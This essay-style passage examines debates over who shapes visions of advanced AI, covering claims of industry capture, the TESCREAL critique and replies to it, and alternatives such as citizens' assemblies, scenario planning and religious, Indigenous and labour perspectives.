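James O'Sullivan, who teaches digital humanities at University College Cork, argues in *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (Noema, December 2025) that capture has already happened with AI. He says company heads who warn about superintelligence make themselves look like humanity's guardians, a role that conveniently requires huge investment, light regulation and few decision-makers.

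The concentration of resources is the best-documented part of this case. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), companies now produce over 90% of notable AI models and publish least about the most capable ones. Outsiders therefore struggle to check companies' claims about their own systems.

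But the companies that own the chips are not always the ones promoting visions of AGI. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic get almost all their computing power from cloud providers. It estimates that OpenAI used about 10% to 15% of the world's supply at the end of 2025, and that the leading developers together probably used less than half. Much of the rest runs services unrelated to superintelligence.

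Governments also rely on people from companies for advice. In 2023 Neil Thompson and two colleagues reported in *Science* that almost 70% of new PhDs in AI took jobs in industry in 2020, up from 21% in 2004. In April 2024 the US Department of Homeland Security appointed a 22-member board on AI safety. More than half the members were chief executives, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. The others included civil rights leaders, a state governor and one university academic, the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li. O'Sullivan adds that the effective altruism movement encourages its members to take government jobs. He quotes Jason Matheny, one of the officials associated with the chip controls, on effective altruists who "pick low-hanging fruit within government positions".

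OpenAI spent about $1.8 million on lobbying the US government in 2024, up from $260,000 the year before. Campaign funding is far larger. In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's Greg Brockman and others started a political fund with more than $100 million to oppose strict AI laws. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports regulation. This spending supports competing visions, but AI companies and their investors have paid for much of the campaigning on both sides.

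Governments have borrowed some of the companies' words. In July 2023 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum, and two months later Britain renamed its Foundation Model Taskforce the Frontier AI Taskforce. American states have since written "frontier" into their laws. The European Union instead wrote about "general-purpose" models.

O'Sullivan thinks the borrowed word has changed what the law covers. He points out that the strongest obligations in Biden's 2023 order applied to very large future models. Europe supports his argument less well. The first draft of the EU's AI Act, in 2021, dealt only with particular uses of AI. Legislators later added rules on the largest models, but the final law also bans some uses, such as certain kinds of social scoring.

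O'Sullivan's last argument is about claims that progress is inevitable. "When tech leaders say we can't stop progress," he writes, they mean that nobody can stop them. Barkett notes that Altman's *The Intelligence Age* starts the story of AI with people learning to melt sand, which makes the rest seem to follow naturally.

O'Sullivan also thinks that forecasts putting human-level AI five to 20 years away suit the companies, since the date is near enough to justify investment and far enough away to put off accountability. Such forecasts slipped for decades but have not been slipping lately. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) cites measurements by the evaluator METR showing that the longest software tasks leading models complete about half the time grew from about four minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026.

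There is little evidence that talk of inevitability persuades the public, since most Americans in the 2023 survey wanted regulation to slow AI down. It has had more effect on people inside the industry. Altman told Musk in a 2015 email that one reason to start a laboratory was that AI could not be stopped.

### Gebru and Torres on the ideas behind AGI

Timnit Gebru, the computer scientist who founded DAIR, and the philosopher Émile Torres asked in a 2024 paper why so many organisations want to build AGI. In the abstract, which the Center for Genetics and Society quotes, they first argue that engineers can test a system built for a specific use, but nobody can properly test an undefined one for safety, so a promise of "safe AGI" has no clear meaning.

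Gebru and Torres trace the appeal of AGI to a family of beliefs they call TESCREAL, an acronym for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Adherents of the first four imagine people using technology to become something greater than human, often by merging with machines and spreading through space. Rationalism is the community Yudkowsky founded to improve people's reasoning. Longtermism is the view that the effects of our actions on the far future are among the most important considerations in ethics.

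In Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Torres argues that these beliefs drive both the people who want to build AGI quickly and those who fear it, since both groups expect advanced technology to bring a magnificent future if it goes well. Torres accepts that Microsoft and Google want profit but calls this only part of the explanation. O'Sullivan disagrees, at least about OpenAI, which he thinks is really driven by profit.

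Torres worries most about the arithmetic of longtermism. Bostrom has estimated that the future could hold at least 10⁵⁸ people living in computer simulations. If so, cutting the risk of extinction by one part in 10³⁶ would save 10²² lives on average. By this reasoning, that tiny reduction matters more than rescuing all of the about 1.3 billion people who live in severe poverty today, and such reasoning might seem to justify almost anything.

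DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* summarises the paper's broader claim that the thinking behind AGI has its roots in the Anglo-American eugenics movement of the twentieth century. Torres points out that Julian Huxley, an early advocate of transhumanism, was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. Torres also found an old email in which Bostrom wrote that Black people were less intelligent than white people. Bostrom apologised for using a racial slur in the email but, according to Torres, did not withdraw the claim about race.

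Ahmed et al. (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, extend the argument to AI safety. They say that visions of saving humanity rest on a picture of the human being that leaves out Black and marginalised people. They also argue that fear of an apocalypse has made believers want to build AGI first, rather than stopping them from building it. The founding of OpenAI fits that description well.

Intellectual ancestry is weak evidence of what people believe now. Francis Galton, Karl Pearson and Ronald Fisher built much of modern statistics and were also eugenicists, but we can infer little from this about what today's statisticians believe. Gebru and Torres have stronger evidence for their claims about the network of people. Emails and investment records show that Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Tallinn, all of whom Torres places in the bundle, influenced or funded the founders of leading AI companies. That evidence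 doesn't establish that the founders were thinking about trillions of simulated people.

### Sincere believers and lumped beliefs

In *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, Ozy Brennan accepts part of this analysis. Brennan compares the word "TESCREAL" to "liberal democracy", a term that would help a medieval peasant see what Republicans and Democrats have in common. Yudkowsky and Andreessen disagree bitterly about whether to build AI, but both assume that human minds are not unique and that our descendants could spread to the stars. A newcomer to Silicon Valley may not notice these shared assumptions without help.

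Brennan objects that Torres treats people who hold one of the beliefs as if they held them all. An effective altruist may worry about AI without wanting to become a machine or settle the galaxy. Torres has said that effective altruists who work only on poverty or animal welfare don't count as believers. But the Truthdig article defines a believer as anyone linked to more than one of the seven movements, which is a very loose test.

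Brennan also thinks the arithmetic matters less than Torres supposes. Longtermist philosophers mostly treat tiny probabilities of enormous gains as a paradox to solve. People who work on AI risk generally expect powerful AI within decades, so they can want to prevent a disaster that would kill their own children without valuing simulated people. If Brennan is right, the main disagreement is about how likely that disaster is. That would also explain why many people who have never heard of cosmism signed the 2023 extinction statement.

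*Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) draws a more general distinction between a concept and a conception. Nearly everyone accepts the concept of justice, but groups hold different conceptions of what it requires. Similarly, someone can reject the version of AI safety that treats AGI as humanity's destiny and still want AI to be safe. Critics who separate the concept from the conception can propose an alternative, and can recognise that some people hold the rejected version in good faith.

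The evidence that the founders acted in good faith is fairly strong. Altman and Musk wrote about the danger in private emails, where they had no public audience. O'Sullivan's best evidence against their sincerity comes from November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman for a lack of candour. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and Altman returned within five days. Most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board. Employees were also about to sell shares at a valuation of about $86 billion, so they had a financial reason to want him back.

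Capture can happen even when a company head is sincere. Officials may trust a sincere one more readily than a cynical one, and the company gains the same advantage either way.

The stronger reply to O'Sullivan is that warnings about AI have led to rules the companies did not want. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047, a Californian bill prompted by fears of catastrophe. If company heads warned of disaster only to avoid regulation, the warnings have partly backfired. Altman's 2023 proposal to license powerful models is more suspicious, because a $10 million licence could bankrupt a start-up but would barely affect a company with $10 billion in revenue. But Congress never adopted the proposal.

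### A wrong bet, missing people and frozen values

If a few visions did crowd out the rest, the most familiar harm would be that everyone bet on the wrong future. Utilities kept buying light-water reactors because others had, and Joyner and colleagues thought medical research had made a similar mistake about genes. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues call it a "goal lottery" when luck or incentives decide what a field pursues. In the 1980s, for instance, the AI industry invested heavily in expert systems while neural networks were out of favour. Neural networks recovered partly because graphics chips happened to suit them, and partly because CIFAR, a Canadian research institute, began funding a small group around Geoffrey Hinton in 2004, when most of the field had lost interest.

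An example with invented numbers shows when it is better to fund more than one approach. Suppose a funder has ten grants and two approaches to AI, only one of which can work. The funder puts the chance at 60% for the first approach and 40% for the second. If three grants are enough to make the right approach succeed, the funder should give seven to the first and three to the second, which guarantees success. Giving all ten to the first would succeed only 60% of the time. But if success takes eight grants, any split that gives each approach at least three is certain to fail, and the funder should back the first approach alone. The largest AI models may now be so expensive that they are like the eight-grant case. Most research on how to test AI or use it in hospitals is much cheaper.

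A vision may also do harm by leaving out people who have to live in the future it describes, even if its predictions are right. O'Sullivan describes warehouse workers who take orders from handheld devices, and workers in poorer countries who watch videos of child abuse so that AI can learn to filter them. He points to Boxtown, a largely Black district of Memphis, where he puts the nitrogen oxides and other pollutants from Musk's AI company at 1,200 to 2,000 tons. O'Sullivan thinks that talk of superintelligence distracts people from such harms. Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent sign of this in their experiments, but the people harmed can be left out of decisions even if no one is distracted.

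Visions can also fix values too early, which MacAskill's viatopia is meant to avoid. Gallup found that 4% of Americans approved of marriage between Black and white people in 1958, and 94% did in 2021. An AI built in 1958 to uphold American values, and protected against later changes, would have enforced a view that almost every American now rejects. Consulting more people would not have prevented this, since nearly everyone in 1958 would have given the same answer. The remedy would have been to leave the AI's rules open to revision.

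### Why some agreement is necessary

A field can also suffer from too little agreement. Chip makers advanced together because their suppliers shared a timetable. If fifty groups each hold a different vision of AI, they may coordinate on none of them, and the richest company can then do as it likes. O'Sullivan's alternatives include worker-run data trusts and small community-run models, but neither would stop a company from building superintelligence. He also suggests international limits on the most dangerous research, but governments would be unlikely to agree to those unless they shared a view of the danger, probably one close to the view he criticises.

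People who disagree about the future can still defeat a proposal they all oppose. In 2025, objections from groups with little else in common defeated a proposed block on state AI laws. Governments with opposite visions can also agree on a narrow limit, as the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain did in 1963 when they banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

That ban was fairly easy to check, because tests in the atmosphere spread fallout that other countries could detect. A limit on AI training would need inspectors, new equipment and years of cooperation, as in Plan A, and governments seem unlikely to pay for all this without a common idea of what it is for. So a variety of visions seems to do little harm when people are choosing among futures or blocking a bad law, but more when they have to build something together.

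### Citizens' assemblies

O'Sullivan would give citizens' assemblies real authority over some uses of AI, such as facial recognition by a city's police. He argues that people can decide such questions without understanding how engineers train a model, just as they can debate transport policy without understanding engines.

The best-known success of such assemblies was in Ireland. In 2017 an assembly of 99 randomly chosen citizens and a judge recommended giving parliament the power to legalise abortion. The government put the question to a referendum in May 2018, and 66% voted in favour. Campaigners had been pressing for change for years, so a referendum might have happened anyway, but the assembly recommended a more liberal law than many politicians had expected.

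The outcome was worse in France. President Macron promised to pass on the proposals of a 150-member climate convention "without filter", but his government weakened or dropped many of them. In 2021 the members rated the government's response 3.3 out of 10 on average.

The timing of public discussion matters too. Palmås, Benner and colleagues (2026) argue in *Technological Excellence Requires Human and Social Context* that in several regions public discussion of GM crops began only after companies had settled what to develop and how to sell it. In Britain's national debate of 2003, more than half of the about 37,000 people who returned a form said they never wanted GM crops grown there. The government still approved one GM maize in principle the next year, but its maker withdrew it for commercial reasons.

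Taiwan is the clearest case involving AI. In March 2024 its digital ministry sent text messages to 200,000 random phone numbers and selected about 450 people for an assembly on online fraud, including advertisements that used AI to fake celebrities' endorsements. The participants wanted platforms to verify advertisers and to share liability if they did not. Parliament passed a law with similar provisions that July. But ministers already wanted to act against fraud, and much of the evidence for the assembly's influence comes from Audrey Tang, the minister who organised it.

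Companies have consulted the public on a smaller scale. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. Anthropic trained an experimental model on the results but did not release it. In 2024 it added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for Claude 3. The exercise had some effect, but Anthropic chose which of the public's rules to use.

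### Contrasting scenarios

Planners can also write several futures so that no single one dominates. For its first set of AI scenarios, the Government Office for Science and more than 70 experts picked five uncertainties, such as how capable AI would become and how far countries would cooperate. Two extreme outcomes for each gave 32 combinations. The planners removed those that made no sense, which left 13, and the experts voted for the five most useful. The new set, published in June 2026, adds a sixth uncertainty about jobs. Its five futures run from "Slow Burn", in which progress slows and disruption is mild, to "Take-Off", in which AI outperforms experts at virtually every mental task and rivalry pushes safety aside.

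The office gives no probabilities and leaves out any action by the British government, so that officials can try their own policies in each future. A retraining scheme that works in "Slow Burn" might be useless in "Take-Off". The office says departments have widely used the earlier set to test policies, but its summary and introduction name no decision that changed as a result.

*The future of AI*, by the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, presents five scenarios that vary in how fast AI progresses and whether one actor or many control it. Each scenario has two possible endings. In "Plateau", model capabilities have levelled off by late 2026. That has not happened, but other scenarios cover rapid progress, so a planner who used all five would have been prepared. The centre offers the scenarios for testing policies but does not report any policy that changed because of them.

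An older example came closer to changing policy. In 1991 and 1992, 22 South Africans from across the political divide met at Mont Fleur, near Cape Town, and wrote four futures for the country after apartheid. One, a warning named after Icarus, described a popular government that spends too much and wrecks the economy. A participant, Trevor Manuel, became finance minister in 1996 and ran a cautious budget. He later said that his policy did not come directly from Mont Fleur but that some of it could be traced back there. Foreign investors were also pressing the new government to be careful.

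Scenario sets mainly address the risk of planning for the wrong future. They do less about who is left out, because experts usually choose both the uncertainties and the outcomes. The Mont Fleur scenarios may have had more influence because some of the people who wrote them later served in government.

### Visions from other traditions

Most people belong to a traditional religion, but religious views are largely absent from strategic discussions of AI, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Futures*. The institute has published essays from several faiths. An Islamic essay from 2024 describes a good future as one in which people can still refuse AI, individually and collectively. A Hindu essay expresses hope that AI will serve human welfare, sustainability and spiritual growth. In a third essay, David Zvi Kalman argues that Jewish thought offers a distinctive perspective on AI.

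The option to refuse adds something, since the company essays describe what everyone will receive, with little about people who do not want it. But the institute reports no decision that any of these essays changed. Its programme also shows how hard it is to escape a dominant vision, because the institute organised the 2023 pause letter, and Torres places both the institute and its main funder, Buterin, in the TESCREAL world. Religious leaders have also approached the companies directly. Microsoft and IBM signed the Vatican's Rome Call for AI Ethics in 2020, but it is hard to find a product that either company changed because of it.

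African thinkers have offered another starting point. In a 2020 paper, Sabelo Mhlambi criticised the idea, which he thinks AI inherited, that reasoning makes someone a person. He preferred ubuntu, the southern African idea that people become persons through their relationships with others. His paper has had no obvious effect on law, but Masakhane, a network of volunteers across Africa, has expanded what people can use. Since 2019 it has built data sets and translation models for more than 30 African languages, many of which large companies had neglected.

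Indigenous groups have had some success with rules about data. O'Sullivan names the First Nations Information Governance Centre in Canada, which promotes the principles that First Nations should own, control, possess and have access to information about themselves. In 2010 Canada's federal research funders adopted an ethics policy that refers to these principles and calls for researchers to engage with Indigenous communities their work is likely to affect. In New Zealand the Māori broadcaster Te Hiku Media collected about 300 hours of recorded speech in ten days, built speech recognition software for the Māori language, and refused to hand the recordings to foreign companies.

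Workers have won some of the most concrete limits on AI. After a 148-day strike in 2023, Hollywood's film and television writers got a contract under which studios cannot make them use AI or credit it as an author. The writers had no detailed vision of AI's future, but they had leverage because the studios could not easily make new programmes without them.
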